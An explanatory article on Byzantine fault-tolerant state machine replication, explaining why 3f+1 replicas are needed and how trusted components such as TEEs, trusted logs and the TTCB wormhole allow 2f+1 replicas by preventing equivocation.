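# Trusted hardware components that lower Byzantine replication requirements

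## Replication, Byzantine faults and why 3f+1 replicas are needed

Replication keeps a computer service running when some of the machines behind it fail. Several machines each run a copy of the service, called a replica, and a protocol keeps the replicas in step so that clients see what looks like one reliable server. The number of replicas needed depends on what a failed machine may do. If failed machines only stop, 2f+1 replicas can tolerate f failures. If they may do anything at all, for instance because an attacker controls them, the usual requirement is 3f+1. Since the 2000s, researchers have reduced this requirement to 2f+1 by giving each machine a small trusted component that keeps working correctly even when the rest of the machine does not.

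### State machine replication

The standard method is state machine replication. Schneider, in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990), models a service as a set of state variables and commands that change them. In a bank ledger, the balances are the state and the withdrawals are commands. Correia, Neves and Veríssimo, in *How to Tolerate Half Less One Byzantine Nodes in Practical Distributed Systems*, list four conditions under which all correct replicas pass through the same sequence of states. The replicas start in the same state, they execute the same commands, they execute them in the same order, and each command is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same result when run from the same state.

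The order of commands matters because one command can change the result of another. If an account holds 100 and two clients each try to withdraw 80, the first withdrawal succeeds and the second fails, so two replicas that process them in opposite orders record different clients as having withdrawn the money.

It is easy to make a service non-deterministic by accident. A file server that stamps each file with the time from its own clock is non-deterministic, because no two clocks agree exactly. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes this problem in a replicated network file system. One replica, the leader, picks the time and attaches it to the request, so that the replicas agree on both. The other replicas still need a deterministic way to reject a bad value, because a faulty leader could send them all the same wrong time.

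Once the four conditions hold, a client can filter out wrong answers by waiting for f+1 replicas to return the same result. At most f replicas are faulty, so at least one of those f+1 is correct and the result is right. Schneider points out that 2f+1 replicas are enough for this kind of voting, because the correct ones remain a majority after f failures. The requirement rises to 3f+1 because the correct replicas must first agree on one order of commands despite interference from faulty ones.

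### Faults, timing and proof of origin

A replica with a crash fault stops permanently. A replica with a Byzantine fault behaves arbitrarily, which includes lying and colluding with other faulty replicas. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease describe generals who are camped around a city and can communicate only by messenger, and some of whom are traitors. With three generals, one traitor can defeat any scheme. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant reports that the commander said "retreat". Either the commander gave two different orders or the other lieutenant is misreporting, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which. Lamport, Shostak and Pease had already proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that tolerating f faults requires 3f+1 participants. Until then, by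 Lamport's account, people generally assumed that a three-processor system could tolerate one faulty processor.

A replication protocol must provide both safety and liveness. Safety means that all correct replicas execute the same requests in the same order. Liveness means that requests are eventually executed, which rules out a service that stays safe by halting forever.

Liveness depends on the network, because no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement if messages may take any length of time and even one replica may crash. Practical protocols therefore assume partial synchrony. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) introduced this model. In the version most protocols use, the network may delay messages without limit until some unknown moment, called the global stabilization time, after which every message arrives within a fixed bound.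 Protocol designers usually rely on that moment only for liveness and make safety independent of timing, so an attacker who slows the network can stall the service but cannot corrupt it. Because messages may be delayed without limit before that moment, a replica that hears nothing from a peer cannot distinguish a failed peer from one whose messages are late.

Replicas also need to know who sent each message, and they commonly use digital signatures or message authentication codes (MACs) for this. A sender creates a digital signature with a private key that only it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The recipient can pass the signed message on to a third party, who will also accept it as proof of origin. This property is called transferable authentication. A MAC is a checksum computed with a secret that the sender and recipient share. It satisfies the recipient but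 proves nothing to anybody else, since the recipient could have computed it too. MACs are much faster than signatures. On the 200 MHz processor that Castro and Liskov used for their 1999 figures, one signature took 43 milliseconds and one MAC about 10 microseconds.

### The quorum arithmetic

Replicas make decisions by quorum, a set of replicas large enough for its matching votes to be final. A quorum must be small enough for the correct replicas to form one alone, because the f faulty replicas may never answer, so with n replicas it can have at most n − f members. It must also be large enough that the overlap between any two quorums prevents conflicting decisions.

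Two quorums of size q, drawn from n replicas, share at least 2q − n members. With crash faults, one shared member is enough to prevent conflicting decisions, because a replica that follows the protocol and voted for the first decision will not vote for a conflicting one. Setting q = n − f and requiring 2q − n ≥ 1 gives n ≥ 2f+1, and at this minimum each quorum has f+1 replicas.

With Byzantine faults, one replica shared by two quorums is not enough, because it may be faulty and vote differently in each. The quorums must share at least f+1 replicas, so that at least one is correct. Two quorums of n − f replicas share at least 2(n − f) − n, and requiring 2(n − f) − n ≥ f+1 gives n ≥ 3f+1. When n = 3f+1, each quorum has 2f+1 replicas.

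| Faults to survive (f) | Crash: replicas | Crash: quorum | Crash: smallest overlap | Byzantine: replicas | Byzantine: quorum | Byzantine: smallest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 7 | 4 |

In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002), the longer journal account of their protocol, Castro and Liskov derive the same bound from a write followed by a read. When a client writes a value, the service must confirm the write after only n − f replicas have stored it, because the other f may have failed. When a client later reads the value, again only n − f replicas might answer. These two groups may have only n − 2f replicas in common. If the silent replicas were slow rather than faulty, all f faulty replicas may be among those in common, which leaves n − 3f correct replicas that both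 stored the value and answered the read. There must be at least one such replica, so n must be at least 3f + 1.

Three replicas are too few to tolerate one Byzantine fault (f = 1). Suppose a quorum is two replicas. *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance using Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes a faulty leader A that sends different proposals to B and C, and tells each of them that it votes for the proposal that replica received. B and C each count two votes out of three, so they execute different proposals. Raising the quorum to three would prevent this, but A could then halt the service by not voting.

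Dwork and colleagues proved that under partial synchrony, agreement requires 2f+1 participants for crash faults and 3f+1 for Byzantine faults, and that signatures do not lower the second figure. Signatures help much more in a synchronous network, where Lamport and colleagues showed that unforgeable written messages make agreement possible with any number of faulty participants. When delays have a known bound, participants can exchange signed messages and compare them before acting. Without a known bound, a replica that waits for messages from all n replicas may wait forever, so it has to act on messages from n − f of them.

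Large systems use the same arithmetic today. *SoK* (Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, 2026) surveys Tendermint, the agreement protocol used by the Cosmos Hub and many other blockchains. Each replica's vote is weighted by the money it has deposited. The protocol assumes that an adversary controls less than one third of the voting power, and a quorum requires more than two thirds.

### How PBFT orders a request

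Castro and Liskov's protocol, usually known as PBFT, is the reference point for nearly everything that follows, including most designs that use trusted hardware. It uses 3f+1 replicas and quorums of 2f+1, and in normal operation it processes each request in three phases.

In the first phase, pre-prepare, the leader assigns the client's request a sequence number and sends the assignment to the other replicas. Each of them accepts it only if it has not already accepted a different request for the same number under the same leader. In the prepare phase, every replica that accepted the assignment announces this to all the others. A replica that holds the leader's message and 2f matching announcements has evidence that 2f+1 replicas back the assignment. No other request can gather that many backers for the same number under this leader, because the two quorums would share a correct replica, and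 a correct replica backs only one request. The replica then enters the commit phase and sends the others a commit message. Once it holds 2f+1 matching commit messages and has executed every request with a lower number, it executes the request and replies to the client.

The commit phase is needed for cases where the leader fails. If a request does not complete in time, the replicas start a view change, which replaces the leader. The new leader may have no record of a sequence number assignment that some replicas have already acted on, and could assign the same number to another request. To prevent this, it must first collect reports from 2f+1 replicas on what they had prepared. Any request that a correct replica executed had been prepared by a quorum, so at least one of the reports comes from a correct replica that prepared it, and the new leader has to propose the request again under its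 old number. Replicas become leader in a fixed rotation, so at most f consecutive leaders can be faulty.

### Equivocation among four replicas

PBFT's guarantees end abruptly when more than f replicas are faulty. *Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) gives an example with four replicas, r0 to r3, a group designed to survive one fault. Two replicas, r1 and r2, are faulty, and the correct ones, r0 and r3, temporarily cannot reach each other.

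Client a sends a request. The faulty pair follows the protocol with r0 as correct replicas would. The three form a quorum, and r0 commits a's request as number 1. Later, client b sends a different request. The faulty pair now follows the protocol with r3 as if a's request had never existed. These three also form a quorum, and r3 commits b's request as number 1. r0 and r3 now have different histories, but each client has received the two matching replies it needs and has no sign that anything is wrong.

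The faulty replicas, r1 and r2, split the service by making conflicting statements about slot 1 to r0 and r3, which could not compare what they had received. They forged no signatures and computed no wrong results, and their behaviour looked correct to r0 and r3 individually. Making conflicting statements to different peers where the protocol calls for a single one is called equivocation. If r1 and r2 had crashed instead, the service would have stopped for lack of a quorum, but it would not have split.

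Equivocation also explains why 3f+1 replicas are needed when no more than f are faulty. In *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Veronese, Correia and colleagues trace the requirement to this behaviour, which they call duplicity. The extra f replicas ensure that quorums still overlap in a correct member when faulty replicas send conflicting messages. Tendermint chains add a deterrent by destroying part of the deposit of a validator caught signing two conflicting votes, but this penalty comes after the fact and does not change the one-third limit. If a faulty replica were physically unable to get two messages accepted for the same slot, there would be less need for the extra replicas.

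### What an extra replica costs

PBFT's running overhead is modest. Castro and Liskov's replicated file system, with groups of four and seven replicas, ran between 2% faster and 24% slower than unreplicated commercial versions. Saving f machines matters more because of the work needed to make replicas fail independently, without which the limit of f faults is meaningless. If all the replicas run the same software, an attacker can use one exploitable bug to compromise all of them with about the effort needed for one. Castro and Liskov concede that replication brings little benefit when failures are strongly correlated, and that their approach cannot mask a software error that affects every replica at once.

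In 1999 they recommended that each replica run a different implementation of the service on a different operating system, with its own root password and its own administrator. The version of their own software described in 2002 did not yet allow different implementations of the service, though an extension did. Besides its hardware, each new replica thus adds the cost of designing, buying and maintaining a system unlike all the others. Tolerating one more fault requires three more such replicas under 3f+1, but only two under 2f+1. Correia and colleagues put the saving at 25% to 33% of the machines, with three needed instead of four for one fault and five instead of seven for two.

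### Trusted execution environments and remote attestation

Many of the trusted components behind this saving rely on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that runs code isolated from the machine's own operating system. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Common Terminology for Confidential Computing* (2022) defines a TEE by three attributes: outsiders cannot read the data inside, alter that data, or alter the code. In Intel's SGX, one widely deployed version, the isolated program runs in a container called an enclave. According to Zhang and colleagues, protocol designers usually assume that a TEE may crash but never gives a malicious result. They also assume that the machine around it can cut off its power, run it at awkward moments, and drop, delay or replay the messages that pass in and out.

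A remote party also needs some reason to believe that the isolated program is the right one. Remote attestation provides this through a hardware-signed statement of which code was loaded. In the IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Attester produces Evidence about itself, a Verifier appraises the Evidence against a policy, and a Relying Party uses the result to decide whether to trust the Attester. Between replicas, the Attester is the trusted component in one machine, and the Relying Party is a peer that must decide whether to accept its messages. The Evidence identifies the program but does not show that it is free of bugs, which is one reason designers try to keep the program small enough to verify.

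## Why preventing equivocation lowers the number, and what else is needed

A replicated service needs 3f+1 replicas partly because faulty ones can make conflicting statements. In 2007, Chun and colleagues built a service that prevented this equivocation and worked with 2f+1 replicas. *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* (Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, 2012) later showed that preventing equivocation lowers the number only when combined with transferable authentication, which the 2007 design also had, in the form of digital signatures.

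### The formal guarantee

To define a guarantee against equivocation, Clement and colleagues assume that a replica p can attach a numbered key k to a message m in a way that receivers can check. They write valid_p(k, m) when p generated the pair and k validates m. Non-equivocation is the guarantee that

valid_p(k, m) and valid_p(k, m′) together imply m = m′.

In a replication protocol, the key usually stands for a slot, such as "my vote on request number 7". A faulty replica can still send anything, including two conflicting votes for that slot, but at most one of those votes will pass the receivers' check. Trusted logs and counters are the usual way to enforce this.

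Transferable authentication is a separate property that digital signatures provide and MACs do not. Without it, a replica can know that p has only one valid vote for slot 7 but be unable to prove to a third replica what that vote was.

### Why neither property is enough alone

Clement and colleagues prove their lower bounds for reliable broadcast, in which one designated sender broadcasts a message. If the sender is correct, it must deliver its own message (accept it as final), and no correct replica may deliver anything else. If any correct replica delivers a message, all correct replicas must eventually deliver the same one. Reliable broadcast needs f+1 replicas to tolerate f crash faults and 3f+1 to tolerate f Byzantine faults. Its lower bounds also apply to consensus and state machine replication because those problems are harder.

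Both proofs assume that some protocol works with 3f replicas in an asynchronous network, where messages eventually arrive but may take any length of time. They divide the replicas into three groups of f, A, B and C, and put the sender in A. The first proof allows the protocol to use non-equivocation but not transferable authentication, and compares four runs.

1. Group C crashes at the start. The sender broadcasts m′. Groups A and B cannot wait for C, so they deliver m′.
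2. Group C is now correct but its messages are slow, and group A crashes just after B has delivered m′. Nothing from A ever reaches C. Since correct replicas in B have delivered m′, those in C must eventually deliver it too, having heard only from B.
3. All replicas are correct, but messages between A and C are very late. Group C receives the same messages as in run 2, so it delivers m′ before hearing from A.
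4. Group B is faulty. The sender broadcasts a different message, m, and messages between A and C are again very late. Group B sends C exactly what it sent in run 3, as though the sender had broadcast m′. Group C cannot tell the difference and delivers m′, while the sender delivers m.

Run 4 violates agreement, although no replica in B contradicted itself. Each sent C consistent messages, copied from a history that did not take place. Signatures would have stopped the attack, because the replicas in B could not have produced a copy of m′ signed by the sender.

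The second proof allows signatures but drops non-equivocation, and it uses three runs. In run 1, group B crashes, the sender broadcasts m, and groups A and C deliver it. In run 2, C crashes, the sender broadcasts m′, and A and B deliver it. In run 3, A is faulty and behaves towards C as in run 1 and towards B as in run 2, while the network delays all messages between B and C. C therefore delivers m and B delivers m′. Every signature is genuine because A signed both versions. B and C could detect the conflict by comparing messages, but they both deliver before they can do so.

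Decentralized Thoughts (2023), a blog on distributed computing, calls the three-replica version of this attack a "split brain". It explains that waiting longer does not help because, under partial synchrony, the time a replica takes to decide cannot depend on the unknown delay bound, so an adversary can always hold messages back until after the replica decides.

In the Byzantine generals story, the lieutenant could not tell whether the commander had issued both orders or the other lieutenant was misreporting. The two proofs correspond to these two explanations. Non-equivocation rules out the first and signatures rule out the second, and 3f replicas are too few as long as either remains possible.

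### Why quorums of f+1 are safe

With 2f+1 replicas, two quorums of f+1 may share only one replica, which may be faulty. Non-equivocation limits that replica to one valid vote per slot. Suppose f+1 replicas have cast valid votes for request x in slot 7. A rival request y would also need f+1 valid votes for slot 7, and at least one would have to come from a replica that has already voted for x. That replica will not vote again if it is correct, and cannot produce a second valid vote if it is faulty. Yandamuri, Abraham and colleagues rely on the same argument in *Communication-Efficient BFT Protocols Using Small Trusted Hardware to Tolerate Minority Corruption*: once a majority has attested to one value at a given log position, no other value can gather a majority there.

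This prevents the failure in the three-replica example, where a faulty leader A proposed x to B and y to C and voted for both. A's vote for x is valid for slot 7. If A labels its vote for y with slot 7 as well, C rejects it. If A labels it with slot 8, C detects that slot 7 is still open and does not execute y. Signatures also let C check the votes for x that B forwards, so C does not have to trust B.

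The argument covers votes for the same slot under the same leader, but a change of leader is harder to handle. The new leader collects reports from f+1 replicas about their earlier votes, and the only one of them that belonged to the quorum for x may be faulty. That replica cannot cast a different vote for the old slot, but it can leave its old vote out of its report. In PBFT, at least one report would come from a correct replica that had recorded x.

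Yandamuri and colleagues note that a trusted log stops a replica from changing an entry but does not force it to reveal the latest one. They ran into this problem when they adapted HotStuff, a protocol in which all votes pass through the leader. Making every replica send its whole log would solve it, but messages would grow without limit. Instead, they keep a separate log for each phase of the protocol, tie log positions to the number of the current leader's term, and use one attestation to report where all the logs end. To show that the attestation is recent, the module can include in it a random number chosen by the replica that requested it.

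### Turning a crash-tolerant protocol into a Byzantine one

Clement and colleagues also describe a general, mechanical translation that turns a protocol tolerating f crash faults into one tolerating f Byzantine faults, without adding replicas or messages. Crash-tolerant consensus needs 2f+1 replicas, so the translation makes 2f+1 enough for Byzantine consensus.

The translation wraps the protocol's send and receive operations in a layer of checks. A crash-tolerant protocol takes for granted that its peers follow the rules until they stop, so the layer has to filter out every message that would break this assumption. It enforces three properties:

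- A message that carries a correct replica's name really came from that replica.
- Every message that gets through is one the protocol could have produced from legitimate inputs.
- If two correct replicas receive messages from the same sender, the histories behind those messages are identical, or one is an earlier part of the other.

The third property is there because a faulty replica could run two copies of the protocol on different inputs and send one copy's output to B and the other's to C. Each output would be valid on its own. An earlier translation by Ho, Dolev and van Renesse instead required messages to arrive in the order the sender sent them. Clement and colleagues point out that a replica running two copies can satisfy this rule, since B and C each receive their messages in order.

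To send a message, a replica increases its counter k, then signs a package containing k, the message, and every message it has sent or received so far. The receiver checks the signatures and confirms that k matches the length of the history. It then starts a fresh copy of the sender's state machine, feeds it the messages the sender claims to have received, and compares the output with what the sender claims to have sent. It also checks the histories attached to those received messages in the same way. The receiver passes the message on to the protocol only if every check succeeds.

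Suppose a faulty replica announces that request y has won slot 7, although fewer than f+1 replicas voted for it. The rules allow this announcement only after f+1 votes, so the replica must attach that many signed votes. It cannot forge them, and if it leaves them out, the receiver's simulation will not produce the announcement. The receiver then discards the message, so the effect is the same as if the replica had sent nothing.

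A faulty replica can still pretend it never received a message, since nobody else can know that it did. This does little harm, because a crash-tolerant protocol must already stay safe when messages are late. But once the replica has used the message to justify a numbered statement, it can no longer omit the message, because every later package must include that statement and only one version of it will validate. Clement and colleagues do not list liveness among the properties their layer must enforce, and rely on the network to eventually deliver messages between correct replicas.

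They concede that the translation is "clearly not a practical strategy", because messages become much longer and each receiver re-executes almost the entire system to check one message. They suggest reusing earlier checks and having replicas agree on periodic checkpoints so that older history can be dropped. The translation is best read as a proof that 2f+1 replicas can be enough. A practical protocol has to justify each message with a much smaller piece of history.

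The receiver's simulation also works only if the protocol is deterministic. Clement and colleagues model each replica as an automaton whose next state and outgoing messages follow from its current state and the message it has just received. If the protocol uses coin tosses, a faulty replica could pick the outcome it prefers and record it as chance, and the receiver could not detect this by simulation. This restriction matters in fully asynchronous networks, where agreement protocols depend on randomness.

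### Which kind of agreement becomes possible

Later work, including Ben-David, Chan and Shi's *Revisiting the Power of Non-Equivocation in Distributed Protocols* (2022), re-examined how much non-equivocation can achieve. One correction concerns agreement with validity, a common requirement that if all correct replicas start with the same value, they must decide on that value. Bhadauria and Choudhury's *Brief announcement* (2018) showed that no asynchronous protocol can satisfy this requirement with 3f or fewer replicas, even with both non-equivocation and transferable authentication.

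A case with three replicas, A, B and C, and one possible fault shows why. A starts with 0, B starts with 1, and neither receives anything from C. Since C may have crashed, A and B have to decide without it. But B may instead be faulty, and C may be correct but slow and holding a 0. Both correct replicas would then have started with 0, so A has to choose 0. By the same reasoning, B has to choose 1. If C has crashed, A and B are both correct and have decided differently. In the case where B is faulty, it still follows the protocol, starting from 1, so there is no conflicting statement to block and no forged signature to detect.

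Ben-David and Nayak (2021), in *Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication*, use the term "strong agreement" for the version that counts only the inputs of correct replicas. It requires more than 3f replicas in any asynchronous or partially synchronous system, even if faulty replicas can only crash. Non-equivocation lowers the number for weak agreement, which also accepts the inputs of faulty replicas. Aguilera, Ben-David and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of RDMA on Agreement*, applied Clement and colleagues' construction to replicas that share memory and also reached 2f+1 for weak agreement.

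The weak version is usually enough for replicated services, because the values to be ordered come from clients. Yandamuri and colleagues require only that the chosen value pass an external check, such as whether a client issued the command. If two clients have sent genuine requests, either request may take slot 7, whichever replica proposed it.

Other applications do depend on strong agreement. In *Asynchronous MPC with a Strict Honest Majority Using Non-equivocation*, Backes, Bendun and colleagues (2013) designed a protocol for multiparty computation, in which participants jointly compute a result from private inputs. The protocol was meant to tolerate faults in fewer than half the participants. In an early step, the participants run a separate agreement for each participant to decide whether it has supplied its input. Bhadauria and Choudhury showed that, because these agreements lack validity,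 honest participants may wait forever to learn whose inputs to use.

### The role of the network

Preventing equivocation does not make the network more reliable. Ben-David and Nayak express this through a property they call unidirectionality, which means that if two correct replicas send each other a message in the same round, at least one of the messages arrives before its recipient starts the next round. Trusted logs and counters cannot provide unidirectionality in general when there are more than 2f replicas and f is at least 2.

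In a system of five replicas, A to E, two of which may be faulty, everything D and E send may be delayed while messages from the other three arrive promptly. D cannot tell whether E has crashed, so it has to move on without hearing from E, and E moves on without D for the same reason, even though both are correct. Mechanisms based on shared memory prevent this by providing unidirectional rounds, which Ben-David and Nayak prove can do everything that trusted counters can. For weak agreement, both kinds of mechanism reach 2f+1 replicas.

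Replicas can do without trusted hardware if the network has a known delay bound, because they have time to compare signed messages before acting. *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (2017) gives an example with five replicas, where replicas 2 and 3 are faulty. Replica 3 is the leader and sends one proposal to replica 2 and a different one to the three correct replicas. The correct replicas forward what they received. Replica 2 forwards its conflicting proposal to replica 1 but not to replicas 4 and 5. Replicas 4 and 5 see f+1 matching requests to commit and no sign of fraud, so they commit. Replica 1 has seen both proposals, so it holds back until replicas 4 and 5 notify it, and then accepts their value. If the leader had sent conflicting proposals to two correct replicas, forwarding would have exposed the conflict to all the correct replicas.

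Forwarding can substitute for non-equivocation. *Consensus in the Unknown-Participation Message-Adversary Model* (2023) uses two rounds of ordinary signed communication to simulate one round without equivocation. Participants broadcast signed messages in the first round and forward what they received in the second. Each then uses the forwarded copies to decide whether to accept a sender's message or record a placeholder.

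The limits under synchrony also depend on details of the model. In *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right*, Sridhar, Tas and colleagues argue that different assumptions about clients explain why a 1983 result by Dolev and Strong tolerates up to 99% faulty participants while other results put the limit at one half.

A synchronous protocol's safety depends on messages arriving within the delay bound. Designers therefore have to choose a generous bound, which makes such protocols slow in practice, as Ben-David and Nayak note. With trusted modules, a service can remain safe however late messages are, but it depends on the modules working correctly.

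Madsen and Debois (2020), in *On the Subject of Non-Equivocation*, found that researchers had been using "non-equivocation" in subtly different senses, and distinguished two of them for synchronous networks. Under strong non-equivocation, agreement takes one round and tolerates any number of faulty replicas short of all of them. Under weak non-equivocation, it takes f+1 rounds and requires more than 2f replicas. They match the strong form to Byzantine broadcast, in which all correct replicas end up with the same value. They match the weak form to crusader agreement, in which some correct replicas may accept the sender's value while others conclude only that the sender is faulty. Clement and colleagues' guarantee resembles the weak form because it does not require a replica to send its one valid message to everyone.

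### Faults that non-equivocation leaves untouched

A faulty replica that cannot equivocate still has several ways to misbehave:

- It can stop sending messages, or send them late. The other replicas need timeouts and a way to replace a silent leader.
- It can send its one valid message to some peers and not to others. Madsen (2023), in *Securing Distributed Business Process Model Execution*, describes this as equivocating without lying. Peers can limit the damage by forwarding signed messages to each other.
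- It can present an old record of its votes and conceal the recent ones, unless the protocol demands proof that the record is current.
- It can make a statement that the protocol's rules do not justify. Yandamuri and colleagues note that a trusted log cannot enforce the conditions under which a replica adds an entry, so receivers must check the justification themselves.
- It can tell all its peers the same falsehood.

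The harm a false message can do depends on what it is about. A wrong result sent to a client does no harm, because the client waits for f+1 matching replies. A false report about the outside world is harder to catch, because other replicas cannot recompute it. *When Distributed Consensus Meets Wireless Connected Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives an example in which four vehicles combine distance measurements to locate one of them. If a faulty sensor sends different readings to different vehicles, some place that vehicle at A and others at B. Non-equivocation prevents this split, but the sensor can still send the same wrong reading to all of them. Unless the vehicles have other measurements to check it against, they may then agree on a wrong position.

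## Hybrid fault models, from wormholes to partly equipped systems

Non-equivocation depends on a component that follows its specification even when the rest of the machine is faulty. A hybrid fault model allows for such a component by assigning different failure assumptions to different parts of a system. In 2004, three years before the design by Chun and colleagues, Correia and colleagues used such a model to build the first replicated service that needed only 2f+1 replicas. The trusted part of their system had its own private network and determined the order of requests itself.

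### The wormholes model

Veríssimo's *Travelling through Wormholes* (2006) generalizes the idea. The name refers to hypothetical shortcuts through space that would let a traveller arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. Most of the computing takes place in a payload system, about which the designer assumes very little. Its messages may take any length of time, and its processes may be Byzantine. A small wormhole subsystem has stronger properties. For instance, its processes might fail only by crashing, or always answer within a fixed time. Payload processes can reach the wormhole only through gateways, which are interfaces with a defined set of calls.

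The wormhole's properties hold only at the gateway. If a wormhole guarantees to run a function within 10 milliseconds, that limit covers only the time from when the call reaches the gateway to when the result returns there. The payload process may have been slow to make the call, and it may take an hour to act on the result. Security guarantees have the same limit. A wormhole can ensure that it never signs two votes for one slot, but it cannot stop its host from discarding the signed vote.

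Wormholes can be local or distributed. The parts of a distributed wormhole communicate over their own channels, while local wormholes in different machines do not communicate directly.

Earlier hybrid models also mixed failure types. For example, they assumed that some replicas would fail arbitrarily and others would only crash, although all the machines were built alike. Veríssimo objects that nothing in such a system brings about the favourable mix the model assumes. He has a similar objection to partial synchrony, which assumes that the whole network will at some point start delivering messages on time. In his alternative, architectural hybridisation, designers build one part of the system to have the stronger property, and its construction gives them a reason to believe the property holds.

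The strength of that reason depends on what Veríssimo calls coverage, the confidence that an assumption will hold in practice. He compares two assumptions that look alike, that a local function finishes within a known time and that a message crosses an open network within a known time. The first has much higher coverage, so a system that depends on it is safer.

### Conditions for trusting the small part

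The 2004 result relied on a wormhole called the Trusted Timely Computing Base (TTCB). *The Design of a COTS Real-Time Distributed Security Kernel (Extended Version)* (Correia, Veríssimo and Neves, 2001) describes it as small modules, one in each participating machine, joined by a private network called the control channel. The modules have synchronised clocks, complete their operations within known times and fail only by crashing. At that stage they offered a few basic services, such as random numbers, timestamps and agreement on 160-bit blocks.

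The design rests on three conditions:

- Interposition: the module stands between the resources it depends on and anything else that tries to use them.
- Shielding: neither attacks nor timing faults elsewhere in the machine can affect the module's inside.
- Validation: the module is simple enough for its designers to verify both what it does and how long it takes.

Correia and colleagues tried to meet these conditions without special hardware. Their prototype placed the module inside a real-time version of Linux that controlled the processor and its interrupts, and ordinary Linux ran on top as the lowest-priority task. They assumed that an attacker might gain superuser rights, which normally give complete control of a Linux machine. A start-up script therefore removed the rights to load new code into the kernel, the core of the operating system, and to write directly to memory. Nobody could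 restore these rights until the next reboot. Without the second restriction, an attacker could find the kernel's list of removed rights in memory and overwrite it. The design also relied on a reboot password or restricted access to prevent the attacker from rebooting the machine.

The prototype satisfies the first condition better than the other two. The module shares the kernel's memory, so any kernel bug that gives an attacker another way to write to that memory would expose the module. The kernel is also far too large to verify as the third condition requires. Correia and colleagues acknowledge that real-time Linux can be as insecure as Linux. They present the prototype as a compromise between cost and resilience, and recommend tamper-proof hardware where the module needs very high coverage.

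Each server also has to reach its module through an operating system that may be hostile. The server and the module establish a secret key and use it to detect altered or replayed calls. The operating system can still block the calls, and a server that cannot reach its module counts as one of the f faulty ones.

### Ordering requests with 2f+1 replicas

For the replicated service, Correia and colleagues added a Trusted Multicast Ordering service to the TTCB. The modules have too little capacity to carry the requests, so the requests travel over the ordinary network and the modules handle only their hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a message, and finding two messages with the same hash is infeasible in practice.

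With 2f+1 servers, a request goes through these steps:

1. A client sends the request to one server. It attaches a separate MAC for each server, so every server can check that nobody has altered the request on the way.
2. The first server sends the request to all the others over the ordinary network. It gives its own module the hash, a message number, the list of servers and a threshold of f+1.
3. Each server that receives the request checks its MAC and reports the hash to its own module. A report does not count if the hash differs from the one the first server gave.
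4. The modules share these reports over the control channel. One module acts as coordinator. Once f+1 servers, including the first, have reported the same hash, it assigns the next number in the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on.
5. Each server asks its module for the result and receives the order number, the hash and a list of the servers that reported it. Servers other than the first forward the request to everyone missing from the list.
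6. The servers execute requests in numerical order and reply to the client, which waits for f+1 identical replies.

Suppose the first of three servers, s1, is faulty. It sends request x to s2 and request y to s3 under the same message number, and gives its module the hash of x. When s2 reports the hash of x, the count reaches two, which is f+1, and x receives an order number. The module at s3 rejects the hash of y, so s3 discards y. The list shows that s3 never reported x, so s2 forwards x to s3, and both correct servers execute it. If s1 had given x and y different message numbers, the modules would have treated them as separate requests, each with its own place in the order.

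The threshold of f+1 ensures that at least one correct server holds a request before the request gets a number. Without it, faulty servers could obtain a number for a request they never pass on, and the correct servers would wait for that request forever. The threshold also means the system needs n ≥ 2f+1 servers, because the f faulty ones may report nothing and the remaining n − f must then be able to reach f+1 by themselves.

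This approach achieves 2f+1 without relying on overlapping vote quorums. The coordinator module chooses the order, so the servers do not vote on it. Because the model assumes that a module never gives false output, two groups of servers cannot settle on conflicting orders. The servers' reports show only that the request is available.

A faulty first server can also ignore the client. If the client does not receive f+1 matching replies in time, it sends the request to f more servers, at least one of which must be correct if the first was faulty. Servers recognise duplicates by the client's address and request number, and execute the request only once. The number of messages normally grows with n², but with n³ when the client has to resend. A malicious client can make the modules run up to n orderings for a single command. Servers can reduce the load by grouping several requests under one order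 number, which adds some delay. Correia and colleagues calculated these figures while the system was still under construction, so they report no measured speeds.

### Avoiding the impossibility result, and what it costs

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement on an asynchronous network. This result, known as FLP, also applies to replicated services, because putting requests in a single order is essentially equivalent to reaching agreement.

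The TTCB design avoids FLP by having the modules decide the order among themselves over a channel with known delays, instead of over the ordinary network. If the coordinator is silent for too long, the other modules can detect that it has crashed, and one of them can take over with the same information. The ordinary network only has to deliver messages eventually, without even the eventual delay bound that partial synchrony assumes.

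The ordering service needs a real-time module only to avoid FLP. Correia and colleagues note that a trusted part without timing guarantees could do the same job if it avoided FLP another way, such as by making random choices.

The control channel must deliver every intact packet within a fixed delay, lose no more than a known number of packets in a given interval, and never split into parts that cannot reach each other. Attackers must not be able to read from it or write to it. In the prototype, each machine had a second network card connected to a dedicated Ethernet switch, with only one machine on each port to prevent collisions. The modules limited their own traffic to keep delays bounded. They also sent every message enough times to survive the expected losses, usually twice on a short-range network.

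Such a channel is plausible inside one building, where an attacker from the internet cannot reach the cables. But servers in one building share a power supply and physical risks, so they are less likely to fail independently. For longer distances, Correia and colleagues suggest private connections over telephone networks, and they consider redundant channels essential to prevent partitions. By Veríssimo's standard of coverage, the design relies on the less secure of his two assumptions, that messages arrive within a bounded time. However, a private channel makes that bound more credible than it would be on the open internet.

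The wormhole in *Asynchronous Byzantine Consensus with 2f+1 Processes* (Correia, Veronese and Lung, 2010) is a local module, without the channel. It signs a numbered message only if the number is higher than the last one it signed. This is enough for a reliable broadcast that tolerates any number of faulty processes. The sender has its message signed and sends it to everyone, and each recipient forwards it before accepting it.

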